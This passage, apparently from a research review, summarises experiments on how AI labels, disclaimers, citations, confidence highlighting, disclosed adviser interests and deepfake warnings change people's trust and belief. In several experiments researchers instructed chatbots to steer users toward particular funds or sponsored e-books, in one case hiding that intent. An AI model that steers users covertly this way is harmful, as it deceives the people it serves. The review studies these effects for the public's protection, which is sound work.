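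The researchers suggest that the notice may prompt the machine heuristic, making a false claim sound like an objective fact, and may also bring to mind a stereotype of AI as cold, making careful explanations in the accurate posts less convincing. The machine heuristic alone would have raised ratings of accurate posts too, so both effects are needed to explain the results, but the experiment tested neither. The researchers also suggest that Chinese audiences are more optimistic about technology than Western ones, but they had no Western group for comparison.

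Attitudes to AI did matter in a more predictable way, as people with relatively unfavourable views of it responded worse to the notice on both misleading and accurate food posts. The notice raised the credibility of misleading claims by 0.69 points among these people and by 1.42 among those with relatively favourable views. It lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.44 and 0.19 points respectively.

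The experiment is a good reason to test labels on health claims before assuming they are harmless. It is much weaker evidence that labels generally favour falsehoods, since Altay and Gilardi found no such pattern with twice as many stories and more than ten times as many people. Researchers could settle the question by showing several dozen posts on many topics to people in more than one country.

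### Labels and persuasion

A reader can think slightly less of a message and still be persuaded by it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment that measured the opinions of 1,601 Americans before and after they read a message from GPT-4o. Each message supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. A third of the participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, a third read that a human policy expert had, and the rest received no information about the author.

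The message raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no detectable difference. Support rose 0.11 points more among people who knew that AI had written the message than among those who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). An AI label therefore probably did not remove more than about a fifth of the message's effect. Labels also made no detectable difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

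Most people believed the label on their message, including 94.6% of those told that AI wrote it and 89.3% of those told that a human did. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded everyone who did not believe the label, the message labeled as AI-written was 1.82 points less persuasive than the one labeled as human-written. A difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the label had no effect. Even if the difference is real, the message would have kept most of its influence.

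Among older participants, the AI label reduced the message's effect by about three points compared with the human label. The label's effect did not differ by party, education, knowledge of the topic or experience with AI.

These results count against both the hearsay view, which predicts that an AI label makes a message less persuasive, and the machine heuristic, which predicts that it makes the message more persuasive. Only 31% of people who saw no label thought that AI was the author, so the label could have had an effect in either direction. The arguments themselves seem to have persuaded people.

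However, the study's conditions favoured the messages. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies about which few people had firm opinions, corrected factual errors by hand, and asked for messages based on evidence and expert endorsement. A personal story might lose more of its force once readers learn that nobody lived through it. The AI label also described the model as an expert, unlike the labels on social media. The sample was large enough to detect only differences of about three points or more, so the study could have missed a loss as small as the credibility penalties in studies of news.

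### Labels on images

If people treat recordings as evidence, an AI label should lower belief in an image more than belief in text, because the label means no camera captured the event.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested labels on social media posts with AI-made images that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. The first of their two experiments took place in October 2023 and the second in December, with 7,579 Americans in total. Each person saw one post, with or without a small banner beneath the image. They said whether they would share it, did an unrelated task, and then rated how far they believed its main claim. These were the changes in belief compared with an unlabelled post:

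| Label | Experiment | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | First | −0.14 SD |
| False | First | −0.23 SD |
| Manipulated | First | −0.27 SD |
| Misleading and altered | Second | −0.28 SD |
| Misleading and AI-generated | Second | −0.34 SD |

The "AI-generated" label had about 60% of the effect of the "false" label, and the difference between their effects could have been due to chance. For Altay and Gilardi's headlines, the figure was less than 30%. The two studies differ in several ways, but this contrast would make sense if people treat images as evidence and see that an AI label undermines that evidence.

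The "AI-generated" label affected belief, but in both experiments it had no detectable effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. The other three labels in the first experiment, which did not mention AI, all made people less willing to share it. People may share an image because it is funny, even if they know that AI made it. However, these results come from survey answers, and some participants said they did not notice the banner at first.

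Every image that Wittenberg and colleagues used was misleading, so lower belief was always an improvement. But platforms also label harmless AI images and leave false claims with real photographs unlabelled. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) tested labels on all of these combinations. In April 2025, 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union saw 24 posts and judged whether each claim was true. A label could help people by making them think harder about the claim, or they could use it as a shortcut and assume that labelled posts are false and unlabelled posts are true.

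| Image | Claim | Example | Accuracy when the feed had labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | False | A migrant mob stormed a hospital in Birmingham | Higher |
| AI-made | True | Lady Gaga will appear in a television series | Lower |
| Real | False | An unknown species has appeared in Chernobyl | Lower |
| Real | True | Someone tried to save ballots from arson | No detectable difference |

This pattern mostly fits the shortcut. Labels helped people reject false claims that came with AI images, but only slightly, raising the rejection rate from 82.1% to 84.9%. They also made people more likely to reject true claims with AI images and to accept false claims with real photographs. The second side effect resembles the implied truth effect, in which readers who see warnings on some false stories assume that somebody has checked the rest.

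Höltervennhoff and colleagues combined the gains and losses in a measure of discernment called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of true claims a person accepts, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who cannot tell true from false accepts both at the same rate and scores zero. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Given how readily participants called claims false in general, these scores roughly correspond to accepting 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and 40% and 25% with them. Labels made people very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, and the result only just reached statistical significance.

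One group saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts. People in this group still relied on the labels, which misled them about AI images when wrong and helped them when correct. By contrast, many of the 18 participants in the researchers' focus groups predicted that seeing mislabelled images would make them lose confidence in labels.

The side effects may depend on how common each kind of post is. The experiment used equal numbers of all four kinds, but in a feed where nearly every AI image came with a false claim, the shortcut would be right more often. The researchers also had to write new captions for the true posts with AI images, because they could not find enough real ones. And they told participants to look for false claims, which people scrolling through a feed may not be doing. Even so, the experiment is better evidence about labels on images than one that used only misleading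 posts. It suggests that a label stating only how an image was made would help Ana little if she then trusted a post that paired a real photograph of the doctor with an invented quotation.

### Health answers from a chatbot or an expert

Researchers who compare AI with a human often choose a human expert, and this affects how large the AI penalty looks. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) varied the true source and the stated source of health answers separately. Their 142 participants read answers to six questions, such as what to do about burns. For half of the participants, health professionals had written all the answers, and for the others GPT-4 had. Whoever the real author was, three of the six answers had a label crediting human professionals and three had one crediting AI. These are the average trust scores out of 5:

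| True source | Label: human professional | Label: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |

Answers scored about 0.22 points higher when people thought they came from a professional, and about 0.08 points higher when GPT-4 had actually written them, so GPT-4's answers scored highest when they were attributed to a human. The slight preference for GPT-4's answers fits Huschens and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT and Wikipedia, in which readers found ChatGPT's writing clearer and more engaging. The label's effect gives anyone who wants a machine's advice to be believed a reason to hide its source.

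Each participant saw both labels, which may have exaggerated the effect by encouraging comparison. Most participants were under 25. Two researchers had checked GPT-4's answers against those of the professionals, so the experiment does not show whether a label helps people notice bad advice. A smaller laboratory study, with 40 people, supported the main findings. Sun and colleagues also tracked participants' eye movements, which varied with both the source and the label, but this does not show whether people were checking the answer or merely reading it differently.

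People also rated a chatbot lower than an expert in the second of two German experiments in *AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues. In February 2024, 1,059 people read the same accurate information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, either from a chatbot called ChatAI or from a scientist called Professor Schmidt. On a seven-point scale, they rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 and the chatbot's at 5.11. They rated the information's credibility at 5.38 when it came from the scientist and 4.96 from the chatbot.

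Greussing and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because of the machine heuristic. But participants saw the scientist as more objective, and this difference in perceived objectivity statistically accounted for the whole difference in credibility. Participants rated objectivity and credibility in the same survey, so a general liking for the scientist could have raised both ratings.

Much of what looks like a penalty for AI may be a bonus for the expert. In the table below, the differences are in SDs, worked out from the published averages where the researchers did not give them:

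| Study | What people saw instead of the AI label | Measure | AI's disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues, images | No label | Belief in the claim | 0.14 |
| Toff and Simon | No label | Trust in the outlet | 0.17 |
| Greussing and colleagues | A scientist's name | Credibility of the information | 0.33 |
| Sun and colleagues | "Human professionals" | Trust in the information | 0.47 |

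The studies measured different things, so the comparison between them is rough. For policy, the relevant comparison is between an AI label and no label, because a rule that requires AI labels would leave most human work unlabeled. The disadvantage of an AI label in that comparison is about 0.15 SD. The larger figures are more relevant to a person choosing between a chatbot and a doctor.

Greussing and colleagues also varied how the information appeared. Some people saw it unfold message by message, with typing indicators, while others saw it all at once under headings. The unfolding version seemed more objective, trustworthy and credible, whether the source was the scientist or the chatbot. This supports Anderl and colleagues' suggestion that a chatbot gains credibility when people watch its answer appear. It also explains how people can believe a chatbot more than an encyclopedia but less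 than a professor, since the format raises belief while naming AI as the source lowers it.

### General disclaimers

Many chatbots display a standing notice that they can make mistakes. In the first sunscreen experiment, in October 2023, Greussing and colleagues showed 508 people a conversation with ChatAI. Half also read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality.

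The disclaimer did not detectably change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but by less than the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People's existing opinions of chatbots predicted their ratings far better than the disclaimer did.

Fifty-five percent of participants failed a question about what they had read about the chatbot's data. The disclaimer still had no significant effect when the researchers excluded those people, so inattention probably doesn't explain the result. The disclaimer may have been too general. A notice that any answer could be wrong gives people no reason to doubt the one they are reading. A notice beside the claim about vinegar would show Ana what to check.

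The experiment was too small to show that disclaimers have no effect. The researchers planned it to detect an effect of about 0.3 SD, twice the typical effect of an AI label on belief, but the drops they observed were between 0.1 and 0.15 SD. All of the chatbot's information was also correct, so any fall in credibility would have meant that people trusted accurate information less. Researchers would have to put errors in some of the answers to test whether people who read a disclaimer catch more of them.

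## Whether references, stated confidence and known interests change belief

In experiments, references make people trust AI answers slightly more, but people rarely look at them. Learning that an adviser has a financial interest does little to reduce the adviser's influence. These results only partly fit the idea that people treat a chatbot's answer as hearsay. If they did, they should believe it more once they can trace it to a source, and less if the source is poor or has something to gain.

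### References that few people open

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed answers to nine search queries, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, to 4,927 American adults. The text came from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. One group learned that AI had written the answers. Another saw the same text laid out as an ordinary search result and read that AI had not created it. Everyone rated the answers for accuracy, believability, completeness, trustworthiness and bias, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a 7-point trust score.

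Trust was 0.04 points lower when people thought the answer came from AI. This is weak evidence of a penalty, because the main test counted each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine different people. When Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the groups 500 times, a gap this large appeared in 27% of the reshuffles. People were also 0.14 points less willing to share an answer with a friend when they thought it came from AI, and the evidence for that difference is stronger.

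A third group saw the AI answers with clickable references. Their trust was 0.09 points (about 0.07 SD) higher than that of people who saw the answers without references, a gain roughly half the size of the usual penalty for an AI label.

For some of these answers, Li and Aral replaced one reference with a broken or irrelevant link. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could have been due to chance. The other links in each answer still worked, so the result shows that people overlook a single bad reference, but not that they would trust a wholly invented list as much as a real one.

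One of Google's answers, about how governments fight inflation, wrongly included higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding the references still raised trust in this answer, although anyone who read the article's title had a good chance of spotting the mistake.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Depending on the participant's group, each answer had no citations, one or five. Some participants saw relevant citations, while others saw citations taken at random from the answers to other people's questions. Average trust on a scale from 1 to 10 was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could have been due to chance.

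The citations appeared as numbers, and participants could see the web address by hovering over them. They did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.77%. Among participants who saw five citations per answer, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one.

### What happens when the references are bad

In both experiments, people trusted answers with references more than answers without them. Neither experiment showed that people who came across a bad reference trusted later answers less.

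Two studies differ on whether bad references reduce trust in the answer they accompany. Li and Aral found no detectable loss, but Ding and colleagues found that answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than answers with relevant ones. That would cancel about two thirds of the 0.39-point gain from having citations.

Ding and colleagues write that the gain "held true even when the citations were random", but their experiment leaves open whether random citations are better than none. They estimated that answers with random citations scored 0.13 points higher than answers without citations, but they did not test this difference across all the answers. Their only direct comparison covered answers whose random citations people had checked. These scored 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference could have been due to chance.

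The 0.27-point loss is also puzzling, because a random citation looked the same as a relevant one until someone checked it. Only about a tenth of answers were checked, so those answers would have had to lose nearly three points each to lower the average by that much. But checked answers with random citations scored less than one point below cited answers in general. Part of the loss probably came from chance differences between the groups or the questions they asked.

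Differences in study design may explain the rest of the disagreement. Li and Aral changed one link among several, while Ding and colleagues replaced every citation, so participants who checked were more likely to find something wrong in the Ding study.

### Whether sources help people catch mistakes

Neither experiment systematically compared true answers with false ones, so they can't show what references do to discernment. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, varied whether the answer was correct. They gave 308 Americans difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with an answer from an AI system called Theta. Some answers included an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. These are the shares of participants who gave the same answer as Theta:

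| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The differences are negative because the researchers picked questions that most people had answered wrongly in a pilot. Theta's wrong answers therefore tended to sound more plausible than its right ones.

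Sources alone improved discernment by about 16 points, because people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When Theta also gave an explanation, adding sources improved discernment by about half as much. An explanation without sources made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong.

Although participants clicked on a source for only 22% to 28% of the answers that had them, this may have been enough to explain the result. If sources persuaded about a third of the people who opened them to reject a wrong answer, agreement with wrong answers would fall by roughly the ten points the researchers observed. In written comments, 45 participants said they had disagreed with Theta when the sources contradicted it.

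This supports the hearsay view, because these people traced a claim to its origin and changed their minds. Other participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, which fits the authority view. People were also more confident in their own final answers when they saw sources, even when Theta was wrong.

All the sources in this experiment were real and relevant, and most appeared to be accurate. Someone who opened one could usually find the truth, which they couldn't do with an invented source. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, similarly lists evidence from earlier experiments that access to sources can help people identify wrong answers, and that citations can raise trust even when they support the answer poorly. If Ana's chatbot recommended vinegar and linked to a medical page that recommended antibiotics, the link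 would protect her only if she read the page.

### Showing the relevant passage

A system can display the passages relevant to its answer so that people don't have to open the source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with 162 Americans, who checked 15 details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from news articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third read an explanation by a second AI model.

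The published averages for acceptance and accuracy make it possible to work out roughly how often each group accepted right and wrong answers:

| Supporting information | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 65 points | 45.8 seconds |
| Three passages | 84% | 19% | 65 points | 33.0 seconds |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 39 points | 25.4 seconds |

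With the passages, readers told right answers from wrong ones just as well and spent about 13 seconds less on each answer. They were also more suspicious, rejecting more right answers as well as more wrong ones. An excerpt can leave out something a reader needs, and Irons and colleagues found signs that the full article was better for checking summaries and lists.

The AI explanation was the fastest to use and by far the worst for catching errors. People who read it also trusted the original AI system more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among people who read the full article. But they trusted the explanation itself no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages, so asking only about trust in the explanation would have missed this effect.

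The experiment was a hard test of AI explanations. Irons and colleagues instructed the second model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that it would check whether the answer was correct. The model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead of justifying it. A model that argued both for and against each answer might do less harm.

### Confidence marks and hedged wording

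Another way to help people judge an AI answer is to show which parts are doubtful. Li and Aral gave one group AI answers with coloured highlighting. Green meant Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or none. Some answers had both colours and others only orange. Overall, the highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points.

Li and Aral conclude that showing the AI's confidence reduces trust whether that confidence is high or low, but their figures support this only for low confidence. Trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange (low-confidence) highlighting than for answers with both orange and green (high-confidence) highlighting. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, the orange-only version must have caused nearly all of the 0.16-point average loss, and the version with both colours had almost no effect. No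 answer had only green highlighting, so the experiment doesn't show what high confidence does by itself.

The researchers put orange marks on claims for which they had found conflicting evidence, so it was sensible for readers to trust those claims less. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so it is impossible to tell whether they doubted only the marked claims or the entire answer. They also spent about five seconds less on each answer than people who saw no highlighting, so there is little reason to think the marks made them check more carefully.

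*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found, by contrast, that people agreed with the AI more often when the display marked the uncertainty of individual tokens, the words or parts of words that a model generates one at a time. They were no better at finding its errors. Marking the relations within an answer did not increase agreement, but people clicked on fewer links and did fewer web searches. They may have treated the marks as a sign that someone had already checked the answer.

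*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested the effect of wording by randomly assigning each AI explanation a hedged tone ("might", "perhaps"), a neutral tone, or a confident tone ("without doubt"). Because the tone did not depend on whether the explanation contained an error, this design can separate the effect of tone from the effect of accuracy. The paper describes earlier research in which hedged wording lowered trust and confident wording raised it even for wrong answers.

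Lower trust can be an improvement if the answers are often wrong. Irons and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI's first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", reduced trust and made users more accurate. A hedge may prompt people to think again or look elsewhere. If it only makes them believe an answer less, it can help them tell right answers from wrong ones only when the AI hedges wrong answers more often.

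Suppose, for example, that a hedge lowers belief in any answer by 10 points on a 100-point scale. If a model hedges 60% of its false answers and 20% of its true ones, average belief falls by 6 points for false answers and 2 points for true ones, so discernment improves by 4 points. If the model hedges every answer, belief in both falls by 10 points and discernment stays the same.

Reducing over-reliance on AI does not always lead to better decisions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment with three interventions meant to help people rely on language models appropriately, which means accepting good advice as well as rejecting bad advice. Each intervention made people accept fewer wrong answers in at least some set-ups, but generally they did not improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after accepting wrong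 answers or rejecting correct ones.

### Other users, named outlets and experts

Li and Aral also tested whether feedback from other users affects trust. Below each answer, one group read what percentage of users had found AI information on that topic helpful. The researchers chose these percentages at random, from 65 to 95 for positive feedback and from 5 to 35 for negative feedback. Negative feedback lowered trust by 0.21 points compared with positive feedback, more than twice the gain from references.

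The percentages were random, so any change they made to users' trust was unrelated to the accuracy of the answers. Real ratings could improve discernment only if users could recognise wrong answers, which is hard when an illness clears up by itself.

A named outlet or expert could be a better guide than a crowd, but the evidence that such names affect belief is mixed, partly because experiments compare them with different things. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, naming health professionals rather than AI as the source raised trust. Gallegos and colleagues found no detectable difference in persuasion between texts attributed to a policy expert and texts with no named author. Both experiments used texts that the researchers had checked for errors, so neither shows whether a respected name makes a false claim harder to reject.

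Familiar source names may also have contributed to the results of Kim, Vaughan and colleagues. Participants could read the web addresses without clicking, and some addresses belonged to well-known sources such as the CIA's *World Factbook*. A familiar name could explain why people accepted more right answers, but not why they accepted fewer wrong ones, since the same kinds of names appeared beneath the wrong answers too.

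An outlet's name helps readers tell accurate reports from inaccurate ones only if they know which outlets are reliable. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), annotators without relevant expertise marked about 95% of mainstream news outlets as trustworthy, while annotators with a background in journalism judged 30% of them not credible. The annotators rated outlets, not AI answers that cited them. Still, if ordinary readers trust nearly every familiar outlet, seeing an outlet's name will tend to make them believe its inaccurate reports as well as its accurate ones.

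### Advisers with something to gain

In everyday life, people discount what a salesperson tells them about a product. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested whether they do the same with a bank's chatbot. Participants first decided how much of a regular income to invest, and then chose between two funds that followed the same imaginary stock index but charged different fees. The final value of each fund was proportional to:

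(x − β)(1 − α)

Here x is the amount invested in each period, β is the commission on each purchase, and α is the share of the final value that the fund takes as a management fee. One fund charged a commission of 2 and a fee of 9%, and the other charged 6 and 3%. For someone investing 45, the formula gives 39.1 for the first fund and 37.8 for the second. For someone investing 100, it gives 89.2 and 91.2. The first fund was therefore better for amounts below about 67 and the second for amounts above it, regardless of how the index performed.

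Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. Others could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random. Some investors saw a neutral AI adviser. Others saw the same chatbot presented as their bank's, and learned that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. Two further groups talked to human advisers who earned a commission if the investor chose a particular fund, and these investors also knew about the bonus. These are the shares who chose the better fund:

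| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Paid lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Paid professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

The bank's chatbot was as influential as the neutral one, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The margin of error was about eight points either way, so the bank's chatbot may have been moderately less influential when it promoted the worse fund. But participants showed no sign of the strong suspicion that the hearsay view predicts.

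The disclosure did not detectably help investors tell good advice from bad either. Investors followed the neutral chatbot 87% of the time when its advice was good and 66% when it was bad, a gap of about 22 points. The gap was about 25 points with the bank's chatbot, and the difference between the two gaps could easily have been due to chance.

One reason may be that the disclosure was vague. Investors knew that the bank had an interest in their choice, but not which fund would earn it the bonus. They could distrust the advice in general but could not tell which way it might be biased. The money at stake was also small, since the worse fund usually paid only a few per cent less.

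Both chatbots influenced investors more than the paid lay advisers did, whichever fund they promoted. The professionals, who said they worked as financial advisers, came closer to the chatbots. Only 200 investors talked to a professional, so the evidence that chatbots have more influence than professionals is weak. If any of these advisers had promoted the two funds equally often, 60% to 65% of investors would have chosen the better one, about the same as with no advice.

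Chatbots could easily mislead even people who chose well on their own. Among investors for whom the fund with the lower management fee was better, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did when either chatbot promoted the other fund.

Greubel and colleagues examined the conversations to explain the AI's advantage over human advisers. Investors sent both kinds of adviser similar numbers of messages, and differences in the kinds of arguments explained little of the advantage. GPT-5 mini then rated how persuasive each adviser's messages were, without being told which came from an AI. The AI's messages scored higher, and these scores accounted for much of the gap. But investors knew whether their adviser was an AI, so a belief that machines calculate better may also have contributed to its advantage.

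A clearer warning might work better, but a shopping experiment gives little reason to expect a large effect. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search engine placed sponsored books near the top of its results, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot actively promoted them.

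Another group read beforehand that the chatbot would promote certain books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them. Unlike the bank's customers, they knew exactly which recommendations to distrust, but 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. The drop of 5.7 points was not statistically significant, and a true reduction of much more than 12 points is unlikely.

The sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, so choosing one was not necessarily a mistake. The experiment measured how far the chatbot could steer people, not whether the label helped them tell good recommendations from bad. The label did help people notice the steering. Their average accuracy in identifying the promoted books, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero, rose from 17.9% without the label to 35.1% with it. When the researchers instead told the chatbot to hide its intentions, average accuracy fell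 to 9.5%, and 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book.

After the task, Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and let people exchange their choice for a dollar. The share who kept their book fell by about five points, and by just as much among people who had seen the warning and labels throughout. Those people already had this information when they chose, but many apparently hadn't connected it with the chatbot's advice.

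## Whether people disregard a video they know is fake

In experiments with staged confessions and accusations, warnings reduced a deepfake's influence on viewers, but roughly a third or more of it remained. A fabricated confession is no evidence of guilt, so viewers who know it is fake should judge the person as if the video did not exist. This should be easier than disregarding advice from a chatbot that is selling something. The people who chose sponsored e-books knew that the chatbot was selling to them, but many still followed its advice.

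### A staged confession

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute video in which an invented local official, John Carter, seemed to have been secretly filmed in a bar admitting that he had taken a bribe. The researchers filmed an actor for the real version and put another man's face on him for the deepfake. The control version was the real video with slot-machine noise drowning out the incriminating words.

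Before the video, some participants read a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a general warning, "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 labelled "impossible to say". These were the average ratings in the second experiment:

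| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake confession | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real confession | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Control, words obscured | −0.29 | | |

Without a warning, the deepfake was as incriminating as the real confession. It raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control video. With the specific warning it still raised the rating by 0.91 points, so the share of its effect that survived was:

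(0.62 + 0.29) / (2.14 + 0.29) = 0.91 / 2.43 ≈ 37%

This estimate is rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people. Allowing for the margin of error, the 0.91 points could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.6, so between a tenth and two thirds of the effect may have remained. The first experiment gives firmer evidence that some of the effect remained. The 75 people who saw the deepfake with a specific warning gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 among the 100 who saw the control video. They also thought Carter was less suitable for public office than the control group did.

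For the third experiment, in September 2024, Clark and Lewandowsky used newer software to generate a video of a vegan influencer confessing that someone had seen her eating meat. Among British viewers who received no warning, 87.5% concluded from the deepfake that the story was true, compared with 56% of those who read the specific warning. This experiment had no control video, so it cannot show how much of the deepfake's effect remained after the warning.

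### People who believed the warning

Some participants may have ignored the warning or thought it was mistaken, which could explain why the video still influenced the group as a whole. Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at people who said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers said so. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as for the whole group, and 28 of them said they thought Carter was guilty because of what he said in the video.

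In the second experiment, the 47 people who saw either warning and judged the deepfake to be fake gave an average guilt rating of 0.43. That is 0.72 points above the control group, or about 30% of the deepfake's effect without a warning. But these people were not a random group, and some seem to have answered only "maybe yes" when asked if the video was fake. Someone who is unsure whether a confession is fake has some reason to lean towards guilt.

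When these viewers explained why they thought the video was fake, they mentioned flaws in the video more often than the warning. In the first experiment, 32 of the 52 pointed to something they had seen or heard, and 22 mentioned the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky take this as a sign that people trusted what they saw and heard more than the warning. But in the second experiment, people who saw the deepfake without a warning were no more likely to call it fake than people who saw the real video. The warning probably prompted viewers to look for flaws they would otherwise have missed.

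### General warnings and false warnings

The general warning lowered guilt ratings for the deepfake about as much as the specific one did, although the groups were so small that a difference of nearly a point could have gone undetected. When people rated whether the video was a deepfake on a scale from −3 to +3, the average was 0.27 without a warning, 0.18 with the general warning and 1.88 with the specific one. The general warning made people less sure that Carter was guilty without making them any more likely to think the video was fake.

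A possible reason is that the general warning made people doubt what any video can prove. The warning also lowered guilt ratings for the real confession by 0.69 points, which is why Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings.

Specific warnings can also make people doubt a real video when the warnings are wrong. Participants who read that the real confession was a deepfake rated Carter 0.89 points less guilty than people who saw it without a warning. That was more than half the 1.52-point drop caused by a true warning on the deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky see this as support for a liar's dividend. The warning seemed to come from a social media platform, so a platform that mislabels a genuine recording could help a guilty official much as the official's own false denial might. In the third experiment, the false warning lowered belief in the influencer's real confession by only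 0.44 points, which could have been due to chance.

### A fiction within a fiction

Carter was an invented person in an invented deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that this "nested fiction" may have confused participants about what to judge. Film audiences will call a character guilty of murder even though they know nobody died, and some participants may have judged Carter the same way. If so, the experiments overstate how much a known fake would affect beliefs about a real person. Participants' written explanations showed no sign of this confusion, but the researchers say they cannot rule it out.

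The control video creates another difficulty because people who watched it could not hear the confession and never learned that anyone had linked Carter to a bribe. Those who saw the deepfake knew that somebody had gone to the trouble of faking a confession, and some may have assumed there was a real scandal behind it. Researchers could check this by telling another group about the fake confession without showing it. If that group gave the same guilt ratings as people who had watched the deepfake with a warning, the accusation alone would explain the remaining effect.

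### A fake witness

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) tested specific warnings on a much larger scale, with 1,250 British participants in each of two experiments. Everyone read about an invented hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake of a podcast interview in which a woman named a local politician, Christian Whittaker, as the driver. Before watching, some read that the video had been "flagged as a deepfake, and therefore the content is likely to be false".

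In both experiments, the warning made people think Whittaker was less likely to be guilty, but they still thought his guilt more likely than people who had seen no video did. This finding is much less likely than Clark and Lewandowsky's to be a chance result of small groups. The warning filled the screen for at least five seconds. People can easily overlook a label in a social media feed, so a warning may have a weaker effect in everyday use.

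Spearing and colleagues also tried to make the witness less credible, expecting people to then take the warning more seriously. In the first experiment she spoke with either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier research had found that listeners trust foreign accents less. Instead, people who heard the Indian accent thought Whittaker was guiltier. The researchers suggest that British listeners may notice the flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when the accent is familiar.

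In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with past convictions for fraud. The fraud convictions lowered the guilt ratings, but the warning was less effective with the socialite than with the doctor. Even together, the warning and the discredited witness removed only about half of the effect that the deepfake had when the witness was a doctor and there was no warning.

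The witness's reputation should not matter to someone who knows that the interview is fake, because the woman never made the accusation. But the published test statistics imply that her reputation affected people who had read the warning about half as much as people who had not. Those who had read it seem to have still treated her as a witness. This was partly reasonable, since the warning said only that the content was "likely" to be false.

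Spearing and colleagues suggest that people kept using the accusation because they had nothing to replace it with. The accident report did not identify the driver, so disregarding the deepfake left the crime unsolved. If they are right, the warning should work better when investigators also name another suspect, but they did not test this.

### Damage to politicians' reputations

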